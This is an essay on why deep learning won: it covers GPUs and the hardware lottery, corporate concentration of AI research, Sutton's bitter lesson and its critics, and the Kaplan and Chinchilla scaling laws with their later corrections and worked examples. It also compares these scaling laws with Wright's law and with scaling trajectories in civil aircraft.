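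Researchers were experimenting with neural networks on graphics chips by 2004, but had to use tools meant for drawing pictures. Nvidia's CUDA platform, announced in 2006, let them write ordinary programs for the chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had scientific computing in mind, not AI in particular. Investors disliked the expense, and Nvidia's share price had fallen by 70% by the end of 2008. In 2009 Geoffrey Hinton's group used CUDA to train a speech recognition network. Hinton told researchers at a machine learning conference to buy Nvidia's cards. He then asked Nvidia for a free one, and the company refused.

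GPUs could greatly reduce the amount of hardware needed to train a neural network. In 2012, Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Large networks also needed far more examples than researchers were used to collecting, and the web supplied them. Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project, found candidate pictures through image search. Li and a student calculated that undergraduates would need more than 18 years to label them. They turned to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and finished in two years. Like the chips, the photographs and the labelling website had been created for other purposes.

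### The hardware lottery and its limits

Hooker calls this kind of luck a hardware lottery. A research idea wins when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Software matters because it can make an idea easy or tedious to try. Until the mid-1990s, AI students were expected to know LISP or Prolog, languages good at logical rules but awkward for neural networks.

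Hooker warns mainly about ideas that the field is now missing. Capsule networks, for example, are an alternative design for image recognition that should cope better with rotated objects. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on chips tuned for matrix multiplication. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) applies the argument to the Transformer, which consists largely of such multiplications. A design that trains efficiently gets more experiments and better tools, and its popularity can then look like proof that it was the better design. The paper adds that this does not make the alternatives better.

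The main difficulty with the hardware explanation is that nobody can rerun history with different chips, as Hooker acknowledges. Leech and colleagues call it "obviously" incomplete because it leaves out the training techniques and the mistaken beliefs, though they still regard cheap computation as a key condition. "Lottery" is also a slightly misleading word, because researchers knew decades in advance what kind of machine they needed, and the luck was in who paid for it and when.

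A stronger objection is that deep learning would have succeeded on other hardware. A blog post, *Would we have invented GPUs just to run ANNs?*, considers a world where artificial neural networks (ANNs) run on CPUs but not on GPUs. It puts GPUs' speed advantage at only about tenfold, and concludes that people would have used neural networks anyway and then built special chips for them, several years later than in reality.

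The answer depends heavily on the size of that advantage, which Understanding AI puts at hundreds of times for AlexNet. If CPUs had doubled in speed every two years, they would have taken about seven years to close a tenfold gap and about thirteen to close a hundredfold one. CPUs were no longer improving that fast by 2012, so the wait would probably have been longer.

Google's 16,000 cores are good evidence for the objection, since they show that a rich company could train a large network without GPUs. Google also later designed its own AI chip, the TPU, once neural networks had proved useful. The failed neural chips of the 1990s suggest that few would pay for such hardware before then. The hardware lottery therefore explains when deep learning broke through better than why it won. It seems likely that without GPUs deep learning would still have prevailed, but later, and that a large company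 would have led the way instead of two graduate students and their supervisor with a pair of gaming cards.

### Companies take over

Within months of the ImageNet result, Google paid $44 million for a company made up of Hinton and his two students. Others soon invested too, and Leech and colleagues date a large influx of researchers and capital to around 2016. Companies already had the data and computers that deep learning needed, as well as products it could improve, such as search, advertising and speech recognition. By the early 2020s, the computing for a single training run could cost more than $10 million, which most university groups couldn't afford. Companies now build nearly all of the most capable general models.

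Companies' share of published research is smaller. The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* summarizes a 2020 study by Klinger and colleagues, who identified about 100,000 AI papers in a large online archive. In 2020, a fifth of AI papers had at least one author from a company. Companies were ten times more likely to take part in AI research than in other research in the archive, and other researchers cited their papers more often, after allowing for topic. This count is weak evidence of who makes the leading models, because a company can train one and publish almost nothing about it.

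Klinger and colleagues also found that the papers' topics became more varied from the late 2000s, but this variety stalled in the mid-2010s and then started to decline, even though the number of papers was rising fast. Companies covered a narrower range of topics than universities and concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of computing power. Some of the most prestigious universities, including MIT and Stanford, also covered a narrower range than their size would suggest. These universities were often the companies' main partners.

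This is roughly what Dosi's theory predicts, since a paradigm directs attention towards some possibilities and away from others. It is harder to say whether companies caused the narrowing. The study covers only published work and makes no causal claim, and its data end before the rush into large language models that followed GPT-3. The OECD essay also concedes that concentration may simply have saved researchers from wasting effort on dead ends. It defends variety partly as insurance, because a field that has kept other methods alive will have alternatives if deep learning runs into a serious limit.

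### How far push and pull can be separated

The influences of science, demand and hardware can be separated fairly well for the years up to 2012. Researchers had the main algorithms by 1989, and the demand for speech recognition and translation was even older. Demand for better-looking games, rather than for AI, led to the GPU, since the gamers who paid for the chips had no interest in neural networks. Schmookler described inventions flowing from the industries that make them to the industries that need them, and the GPU fits that description except that its makers did not foresee one of its most important uses.

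By the years around the breakthrough, it is already less clear whether science or demand drove the research. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2018) studied AI papers and patents from 1990 to 2015 and found that research on learning systems shifted sharply towards applications after 2009. The timing fits two explanations, since companies could have been asking for more applications, or researchers could have turned to applications because the methods had begun to work.

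Since then, the same companies have often both developed the technology and created demand for it. Google pays for research on neural networks, designs chips to run them, collects data for training and uses the results in its own products. Each activity makes the others more worthwhile. Cockburn and colleagues expected firms to have strong incentives to keep valuable data to themselves, which would tie the research still more closely to the market, though they also saw many new firms entering. Any estimate of how much progress since 2012 came from technology push and how much from demand pull is therefore unlikely to be meaningful.

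Dosi's account fits both periods, but partly because "economic and institutional forces" is broad enough to cover almost any outcome. Hooker's account is more specific. It identifies the input whose price changed and explains why that favoured neural networks over their rivals. But it applies less and less to the present, because chip designers now build for neural networks deliberately. Hooker notes that a new chip pays off only if its main use lasts for more than three years, which gives designers a good reason to build for the methods that are already winning.

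## The bitter lesson as a rule for where to search

Engineers can't build every design they think of, so they have to guess which ones are worth trying. Dosi and Nelson reject the assumption that inventors survey all the alternatives with full information. They quote Bernard de Mandeville, who thought in the early eighteenth century that warships were less the product of individual genius than of the accumulated experience of generations. With a search heuristic, engineers can reject most ideas with little effort before testing them.

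The heuristic in microelectronics was to make components smaller, so an engineer could judge a new circuit partly by whether it would still work at half the area. If it wouldn't, good performance today counted for little, because rivals would soon fit twice as many components on a chip. Engineers took for granted that smaller was better and gave little attention to ideas that gained nothing from shrinking. AI researchers have a similar rule about computation, whose best-known statement is a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning.

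### Sutton's argument

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods exploiting computation work best in the end, "and by a large margin". He argues that researchers keep building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helps at first and satisfies the researchers, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough eventually comes from people who relied on computation instead. Sutton gives four main cases.

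| Field | Knowledge that researchers built in | What won |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | The special structure of the game | Massive search on special hardware, 1997 |
| Go | Features of the game that reduced the need for search | Search combined with learning from self-play, about 20 years later |
| Speech | Words, phonemes and the human vocal tract | Statistical models from the 1970s, then deep learning |
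| Vision | Edges, simple solid shapes and hand-designed image features | Deep networks with convolution |

The chess researchers took their defeat badly, saying that "brute force" was not a general strategy and was not how people played chess. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because the winning methods relied so little on the human insight that researchers had hoped would succeed.

Sutton's explanation rests on the falling cost of computation. During a single research project, computing power looks more or less fixed, so adding human knowledge is the obvious way to improve a program. Over a somewhat longer period, far more computation becomes available. Suppose that built-in knowledge is worth as much as a k-fold increase in computation, and that the cost of computation halves every T years. A rival with the same budget but without the knowledge catches up after

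t = T × log₂ k

years. With a tenfold head start and a halving time of two years, this takes about 6.6 years, which is longer than most research projects last. If the built-in knowledge also makes the program worse at using extra computation, as Sutton thinks it tends to, the program then falls behind.

In the formula, knowledge gives a one-off head start. But knowledge that made each later increase in computation more productive could keep its advantage indefinitely. Much of the dispute between Sutton and the essay's critics is about how common such knowledge is.

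Sutton recommends two methods that seem to scale without limit: search, in which a computer works through possible moves or solutions, and learning, in which a program improves from data or experience. He argues that researchers should build in only these methods and let the machine make the discoveries.

The essay combines a historical claim, a prediction and a piece of advice, and any one of them could be right while the others are wrong. General methods may have won in the past because computation kept getting cheaper, and they might stop winning if its price stopped falling. Even if they always win eventually, the advice could be poor for a company that needs a product next year, since Sutton grants that built-in knowledge helps in the short term.

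The prediction is also hard to test, because "the long run" has no date. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) describes a similar problem in claims about scaling. Evidence could refute the claim that a model's errors fall along a particular curve as compute grows, but not the claim that new abilities will unexpectedly emerge, because nobody specifies which abilities or when. Sutton himself, in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*), called the lesson an observation about 70 years of history that need not apply to the next 70.

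### How the rule steers work and money

Many researchers nevertheless use the lesson to test new ideas. Andrej Karpathy (2025), a founding member of OpenAI, reports in *Animals vs Ghosts* that people who work on leading language models routinely ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it would benefit automatically from added computation. They use the answer as a proxy for whether the idea will work or is even worth pursuing. This practice fits Dosi's definition of a search heuristic almost exactly. Investors have picked up the phrase too. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the investor Sonya Huang tells Sutton that it may be the phrase she hears most in meetings.

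The laboratories' technical papers also favour scale. OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that performance depends "strongly on scale, weakly on model shape". A researcher who believes this has little reason to spend a year rearranging layers. DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) observes that "the field has been training larger and larger models, expecting performance improvements", and argues that developers should have trained smaller models on more text. This changed how developers used computation, but they still expected more of it to improve performance. Moggi likewise sees innovation moving from the design of representations towards data, model size and computational efficiency.

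The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million and cites projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. In a 2025 lecture, *The changing space of optimization*, Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at Cohere, a company that builds language models, explains why companies accept these costs. Making a model bigger is less risky than inventing a new training technique, and the predictable gains fit quarterly plans, so a manager finds it hard to justify anything else.

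A heuristic also leads people to pass over some projects, though this is harder to document. Khurram Javed, a former student of Sutton's, told Sequoia that the big laboratories are too tied to their products to follow a path on which results get worse before they get better. Javed has a stake in this claim, because he and Sutton have founded a company, Oak Lab, to follow such a path. Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2024), in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, write that people increasingly treat the superior value of larger systems as common sense. Both sources are testimony about how people think, and nobody seems to have counted the projects that laboratories turned down for being too hand-built.

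### Where the human design went

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton the following week in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that convolution is itself a human design. Without it, a network would need many orders of magnitude more computation to learn that objects can appear anywhere in a picture. He also cited a network for self-driving cars that misclassified a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognize red under different lighting. Engineers could teach a network the same thing by collecting and labeling enough pictures, but Brooks argued that this builds in human knowledge just as much as programming it directly does.

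Sutton's essay accepted convolution, and Sutton told Sequoia that the lesson leaves room for "fancy algorithms" as long as they scale with computation. So the disagreement is partly about what counts as human knowledge. A reader's comment under Brooks's post suggests a useful distinction: good built-in knowledge rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. Convolution does this fairly well, because a cat is still a cat in the corner of a photograph. A rule that cats have two visible ears would fail, because some photographs of cats show only one. But even convolution's advantage depended partly on how much training data was available. Later image models built on the Transformer dropped most of it and performed as well or better when they had enough training pictures.

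Other design choices matter more as models grow. In *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, Beren (2026) says that extra computation achieves little unless several conditions hold. The data must keep supplying rarer and harder features, so that a bigger model still has something to learn. The architecture must be able to represent those features and remain numerically stable. The training algorithm must keep reducing the loss, which many simple ones fail to do. Beren thinks developers could only really scale once they had Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls scaling laws a way to quantify the bitter lesson, but adds that better architectures and training algorithms give steeper scaling laws.

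Brooks was therefore right that human ingenuity remains essential. But much of it now goes into understanding how networks learn, and less into understanding chess or traffic signs, which is broadly what Sutton advised. Brooks's argument is a stronger objection to a cruder version of the lesson, in which developers need only buy more computers.

### A list of winners

Sutton's evidence consists of four cases in which general methods won. To establish a rule, one would also want to know how often general methods had plenty of computation and still lost. For example, neural networks displaced Google's word-count translation system despite its generality and scale. The neural networks did make better use of computation, as Sutton could reply, but the rule alone would not have identified the winner in 2007, when both methods could make use of more data.

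The winning systems also relied more on human knowledge than Sutton's essay suggests. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that won at chess in 1997, searched enormous numbers of positions but judged them with a formula its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. AlphaGo started by learning from human games. Its successor AlphaZero learned without them and beat AlphaGo, so the Go results support Sutton's case against building in human knowledge much better than Deep Blue does.

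### Hooker on the falling value of size

Hooker, who proposed the hardware lottery, accepts that scaling worked but argues that it now brings smaller gains. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) treats "is bigger always better?" as a decades-old question in computer science. Hooker's later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, argues that smaller models now routinely outperform much larger ones. Llama-3 8B beats Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* reports that Hooker found the same trend across two years of submissions to a public leaderboard.

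According to the 2025 lecture, one reason is that networks learn common patterns early and with few parameters, and use most of the rest for rare cases. Researchers, including Hooker, removed 90% of the weights from a trained ResNet-50 image classifier, and it lost only about 3% of its performance. Hooker's group also pruned a language model's training text to 30% of its original size and got better results than with the full text. Hooker credits much recent progress to techniques that add little training compute, such as cleaner data, distillation and fine-tuning on instructions.

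The comparisons between models are less decisive than they look. The smaller models are newer, so they show that methods have improved, and a large model that used the same methods might do better still. Parameters are also a poor measure of compute. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, against 3.5 trillion for Falcon 180B. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, training the smaller model took about a fifth as much compute, although it has less than a twentieth as many parameters. Distillation requires a larger model for the smaller one to imitate. Hooker also concedes in the lecture that the largest models ranked highest on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between answers.

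Rare cases may be almost all that matters to someone who speaks a less common language or has an unusual engineering problem. Hooker makes a good case that adding parameters is an inefficient way to handle such cases, but not that handling them has little value.

Hooker expects better returns from shaping the training data and from inference scaling. In one experiment by Hooker's colleagues, drawing up to five answers from a model and choosing among them raised its win rate by more than 10%. This method also uses more computation, but after training. Hooker's evidence is therefore stronger against building bigger models than against Sutton's preference for methods that can use more computation.

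### Cheaper computation, or more money

Brooks also pointed out that Moore's law was slowing. Sutton had called the falling cost of computation the "ultimate reason" for the lesson, so a slower fall would weaken both the prediction and the advice. In the formula above, increasing the halving time from two years to ten would lengthen the wait for a tenfold gain from 6.6 years to 33.

Developers have so far avoided that wait largely by spending more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that training compute is growing fivefold a year. If the cost of computation halved every two years, cheaper hardware would account for a factor of only about 1.4, and the remaining factor of 3.5 would have to come from larger budgets and longer or more efficient use of the machines. Sutton's essay does not imply that budgets will keep rising. The safety report warns that companies may cut back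 sharply if their investments do not bring in enough revenue, which would leave progress more dependent on better algorithms.

### Are language models an example or a victim?

Most people who cite the lesson regard language models as its greatest success, but Sutton is less sure. In the interview with Patel, Sutton agreed that language models use massive computation well, but said they also absorb much human knowledge and can grow only "up to the limits of the Internet". Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would make them another hand-built approach that lost. Such a system would have a goal, try actions, observe the results and keep adjusting its parameters throughout its use.

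Patel replied that language models could be the starting point for this kind of learning. A model that begins with human text gets some hard problems right, which gives reinforcement learning successes to build on. Patel pointed to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is closer to calculation, whereas a system has to discover how the physical world behaves. Sutton saw no reason in principle against starting from human knowledge, but said it had always turned out badly in practice. He speculated that people become psychologically locked in.

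Karpathy concedes to Sutton that people wrote the pretraining text, curated the examples for fine-tuning and chose the tasks for reinforcement learning. But he doubts that the two usual examples, Go and animals, show that a machine could learn everything from scratch. Go is a small, closed world, and animals aren't blank slates. A newborn zebra can run within a few dozen minutes because evolution has already prepared its brain. Developers can't rerun evolution, and Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution", a practical way to avoid starting from nothing.

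Models and simulators can generate synthetic data beyond what the Internet holds, but Sutton told Sequoia Capital that relying on it was "a big mistake", because any simulation is tiny compared with the real world. Javed added that human experts still have to decide which synthetic data are good. Huang objected that some self-driving car companies had trained mainly in simulation and done well, and Javed replied that teams of engineers had to keep correcting the simulators. Yet the disagreement is much smaller than "dead end" suggests, because Javed was content with any amount of pretraining, provided that the model continued to learn afterwards.

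Models that combine pretraining with reinforcement learning have improved greatly since 2025, which supports Patel and Karpathy's view that human text is a workable foundation. This progress doesn't refute Sutton's forecast, because nobody has yet put comparable resources into a general system that learns from experience alone.

Both sides in this dispute accept the bitter lesson but want to build different things. Miniaturization gave chip engineers a fairly definite direction, whereas several directions satisfy Sutton's rule, including game search, pretraining on text, inference scaling and continual learning. Developers pursued pretraining on text because they also had GPT-3 to copy and an Internet full of text. If Oak Lab's approach prevailed, engineers would need different training algorithms and would judge a system by how well it learned on the job, but they would still prefer methods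 that gain from computation. Dosi's theory has no rule for classifying a change that replaces the knowledge and the criteria of progress but keeps the heuristic. The case of the valve and the transistor suggests giving most weight to the knowledge, in which case the change would probably count as a new paradigm.

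## Scaling laws and steady progress along one direction

Sutton's rule favours methods that gain from more computation, but it doesn't quantify the gain. Scaling laws do, and most of them are power laws, in which one quantity varies as another raised to a fixed exponent. A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and each doubling of the input multiplies the result by the same factor.

### Kaplan's formulas

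For OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Jared Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They fitted a separate formula for each input, on the condition that the other inputs were not holding the model back:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and C is the compute in petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10^19 operations each). Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and increasing the compute tenfold lowers it by about 11%. The trends held over more than six orders of magnitude. The exponents matter more than the large constants, which depend on how the software splits text into tokens.

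Taken literally, the formulas imply that the loss can fall to zero, which is impossible because no model can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the curves must flatten eventually, but saw no sign of this in their data.

They also worked out how to divide a fixed compute budget, C, between model size and data. Larger models learned more from each token, so the best approach was to train a very large model and stop long before it had learned all it could. The best model size grew as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. Developers followed this advice quite closely. GPT-3, Gopher and Jurassic-1 ranged from 175 billion to 280 billion parameters, and each was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

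### Chinchilla's different answer

Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and found that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. They reached this answer in three ways. They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time. They also fixed nine compute budgets and looked for the model size with the lowest loss at each. Finally, they fitted one formula to all the results:

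L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, the part that comes from the unpredictability of text itself. The second term is the penalty for having a finite model, and the third is the penalty for finite training. To find the best split of a budget, one substitutes C = 6ND and looks for the point where moving compute from one input to the other no longer helps. At that point αA/N^α = βB/D^β, which gives

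N ∝ C^(β/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, the exponent is one half, so ten times the compute means about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens.

The DeepMind team then tested the prediction by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of compute as Gopher. Their results favoured a model a quarter of Gopher's size with four times the data, so Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, including by more than seven points on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. This is good evidence for the prediction, because Chinchilla's compute budget was nearly 200 times the largest of the nine used in the fixed-budget experiments.

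Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement partly on Kaplan's learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of the training updates shrinks over a run. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every model, which made short runs look worse than necessary. Later work mostly attributes the gap to other causes. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace much of it to Kaplan's team leaving embeddings, the tables that turn each token into a list of numbers, out of their parameter counts. Embeddings are a tiny share of a large model but about half of one with 20 million parameters, and many of Kaplan's models were small. Pearce and Song trained five very small models and analysed the same runs both ways. Counting all the parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, close to Chinchilla's, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74, close to Kaplan's.

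Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result on two datasets. They then removed its difference from Hoffmann's by counting the last layer's computation, correcting the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and tuning the training algorithm for each model size. They found that Hoffmann's explanation was not essential. The last layer turns the network's output back into vocabulary, so the first correction overlaps with the explanation about embeddings. Either way, choices that mattered mainly for small models led companies to spend heavily on models that were too large for their data.

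### A worked example and a correction

The original Chinchilla fit is

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For Chinchilla, N is 70 billion and D is 1.4 trillion. The parameter term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163, so the predicted loss is about 1.94. Of this, 0.25 is reducible, meaning that more parameters and data could in principle remove it.

Suppose a developer has ten times the compute and splits the increase evenly between parameters and data, training a model with about 221 billion parameters on 4.4 trillion tokens. The two terms fall to 0.056 and 0.118, and the loss falls to about 1.86. The total loss drops by only 4%, but the reducible part drops by almost a third, from 0.25 to 0.17.

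These constants are now mainly of historical interest. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot, and found that the formula with these constants fitted them badly. The original confidence intervals were also far too narrow, and justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs. One cause was that the fitting software stopped too early because the Chinchilla team had averaged the errors instead of adding them, as the team confirmed. The other was that the Chinchilla paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

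| | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Parameter term | 406.4/N^0.34 | 482.0/N^0.348 |
| Data term | 410.7/D^0.28 | 2,085/D^0.366 |
| Predicted loss for Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Predicted loss with ten times the compute | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | About 70 | About 20 |

The correction supports the paper's main conclusion. The other two methods had already suggested about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio the team used to train Chinchilla, and the third method now gives a similar ratio. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) later distorted the models' parameter counts on purpose and found that the key results held despite sizable errors.

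The rule of 20 tokens per parameter minimizes loss for a given amount of *training* compute. A company that expects many users also has to pay for inference, which is cheaper with a smaller model, so it may train a small model for much longer. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

### Why the curves might be power laws

Engineers used scaling laws for years without knowing why they hold, and researchers still disagree about the reason. The more common explanation is that text contains power laws. A few words and facts appear very often and a great many appear rarely, so a model that learns the frequent ones first will improve more and more slowly.

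Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, developed a precise version of this idea for the case where data is the limit. Tokens that are n places apart are correlated, but the correlation weakens with distance as n^(−β). (This β is a property of the text and not Chinchilla's exponent.) In a sample of P tokens, random noise hides any correlation weaker than about 1/√P. The distance over which a model can learn to use context therefore grows as P^(1/(2β)). A longer context makes the next token less uncertain, and the uncertainty that more context could still remove shrinks as n^(−γ). Combining the two gives

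reducible loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

Researchers can estimate both exponents from the text using trained models, without fitting anything to the scaling curve itself. The prediction matched experiments with two types of Transformer on two datasets, one of short machine-written stories and one of Wikipedia articles, both tiny by commercial standards. The argument also assumes that a network quickly learns to use the context within its reach. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for n-gram models like those Google once used for translation.

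But scaling laws may not require power laws in the data. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small Transformers to predict random walks on a randomly connected network of about 8,000 points. Although the network contains no power laws, the loss still followed one. When they trained models on increasingly simplified versions of language, the exponent for model size changed steadily, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5.

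In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) go further and argue that the exponents come from general features of the Transformer and its training. On their account, the reducible loss falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of both data and model size, and so to the sixth root of compute. Halving it would take 64 times the compute. Their exponent of one third lies between the two estimates of Chinchilla's data exponent, 0.28 in the original fit and 0.37 in the corrected one. Liu and Gore present their account as a hypothesis that needs more testing, and it is hard to reconcile with the changing exponents that Barkeshli and colleagues measured.

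The disagreement affects how much developers can gain from better data. If the exponents are fixed, better data and designs can lower the whole curve but can't make it steeper, at least until someone finds a different kind of network. If the exponents depend on the data, developers might find text that helps models improve faster.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compare scaling laws to the laws of Kepler and Boyle, which scientists also found by measurement before they had a theory to explain them. It is fairly normal for measurement to come before theory in a technology, as it did with the steam engine.

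### Where the fits mislead

A scaling law is most useful for extrapolating, to predict how a model will perform when it is too expensive to train as a test. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) examined four real sets of training runs using the Chinchilla formula and the standard fitting method. For each set, they searched for other constants that fitted the data at least as well, then extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The fits differed in the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of between 14 and 146, depending on the set.

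Part of this spread came from the standard software, which often stopped before reaching the best fit. But better software would not remove the problem. In an artificial example, two fits, both within 1% of the best possible score, still differed 75-fold.

The differences get so large because the curves are flat. In the worked example, ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 0.07, so an error of 0.07 in the predicted loss, which would look small on a chart, means a tenfold error in the predicted compute. The problem is worse near the irreducible loss. A developer could reach a loss of 1.80 with about 220 times Chinchilla's compute according to the original Chinchilla fit, but not with any amount of compute according to the corrected fit.

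*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports the same weakness in models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. Their scaling laws extrapolated well across one order of magnitude, but predictions further out depended on the irreducible loss, and estimates of it varied greatly between samples. The formula may also be at fault, since Barkeshli and colleagues found that the Chinchilla formula often fits much worse than more flexible methods. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, add that the choice of equation, training set-up and fitting method can each change a study's conclusions.

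The best protection is to predict the result of a larger run and then carry it out, as DeepMind did. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, recommends judging a scaling law by how well it predicts runs left out of the fit, at the scale where people will make decisions. A forecast several orders of magnitude ahead should be a wide range rather than a single line, even though there is little doubt about the general finding that loss falls smoothly with scale.

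### From a scaling law to progress over time

A scaling law relates the inputs of a training run to the result, given the methods of the time. It does not include time as a variable, and it would be just as true if nobody ever trained a larger model. A trajectory is a movement over time, so it also requires something to increase the inputs.

Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, distinguish how a technology's performance changes with a design variable from how it improves over time. The first relationship often follows a power law. For example, doubling the size of a blast furnace cuts its cost by about 40%. Improvement over time tends to be exponential, at rates from 3% to 65% a year depending on the technology. In their model, this rate depends partly on the exponent of the power law and partly on how quickly inventors produce usable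 ideas.

The same reasoning works for language models. If the reducible loss varies as C^(−γ), and compute grows by a factor g each year, the reducible loss is multiplied by g^(−γ) each year. The corrected Chinchilla fit gives a γ of about 0.18. For g, one can combine the growth in training compute described earlier with a rough estimate of progress in algorithms:

| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Effect |
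|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computation | 1.4 | More operations for the same money |
| Larger budgets, and longer or more efficient use of chips | 3.5 | More operations in each run |
| *Training compute, from the two rows above* | *5* | *Moves along the curve* |
| Better algorithms and data | 3 | Lowers the curve |
| *Effective compute, from all sources* | *15* | |

Algorithmic progress is the least certain of these. A 2024 study led by Anson Ho at the research group Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of language modelling performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a nearly threefold efficiency gain each year, but the study's range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly gains from about 1.8-fold to fivefold.

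Chinchilla is a good example of algorithmic progress. By the corrected formula, a model with Gopher's proportions would have needed about twice Chinchilla's compute to reach the same loss. DeepMind got this gain by dividing compute better between model size and training data, without a new chip or architecture.

With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, the formula implies that the reducible loss falls by about 38% a year. If budgets and the use of chips stopped growing and the other two rates held, it would fall by about 23% a year. Those two rates might not hold, because researchers need a lot of compute to test new algorithms. These figures apply only to pretraining, and reinforcement learning has its own scaling behaviour.

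### Wright's law

Economists have a more familiar power law for technological progress. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright observed that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% every time the total number built doubled. In general form,

c = c₁ × X^(−b)

where X is cumulative output, c₁ is the cost of the first unit, and b is about 0.32 for a 20% reduction per doubling. The usual explanation is that workers and engineers learn from experience.

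Wright's law is hard to distinguish from Moore's law when cumulative output grows exponentially, because both then imply that cost falls exponentially with time. In a 2013 comparison covering 62 technologies, Béla Nagy and colleagues found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. But if costs fall with output, someone has to keep producing, whereas a buyer could wait if they fell with time alone.

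A neural scaling law looks similar on a chart but doesn't account for what developers learn from experience. It predicts the same loss for a model of a given size and training set whether the model is the first a company has trained or the thousandth. Wright's law is more like algorithmic progress and cheaper chips, which both depend on what people learned from earlier attempts. Applying Wright's law directly to AI models is difficult because it isn't clear whether to count models, training compute or tokens served to users as output. The product also changes so fast that a unit from 2020 has little in common with one from 2026.

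### Is one design a scaled copy of another?

Neither law shows whether engineers are enlarging the same design or changing it. In *Scaling Trajectories in Civil Aircraft (1913-1997)*, Frenken and Leydesdorff (2000) devised a measure for this and applied it to 143 airliners. They described each aircraft by three technical characteristics, which designers set directly (engine power, wingspan and fuselage length), and three service characteristics, which matter to users (take-off weight, speed and range).

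Six characteristics give 30 ratios, such as engine power to wingspan and wingspan to engine power. Dividing each ratio by the sum of all 30 gives a set of shares that add up to one. If the earlier aircraft has shares pᵢ and the later one has shares qᵢ, the distance between them in bits is

I = Σᵢ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / pᵢ)

If every characteristic doubles, the later aircraft is a scaled copy of the earlier one, so the ratios don't change and I is zero. The more the proportions change, the larger I becomes.

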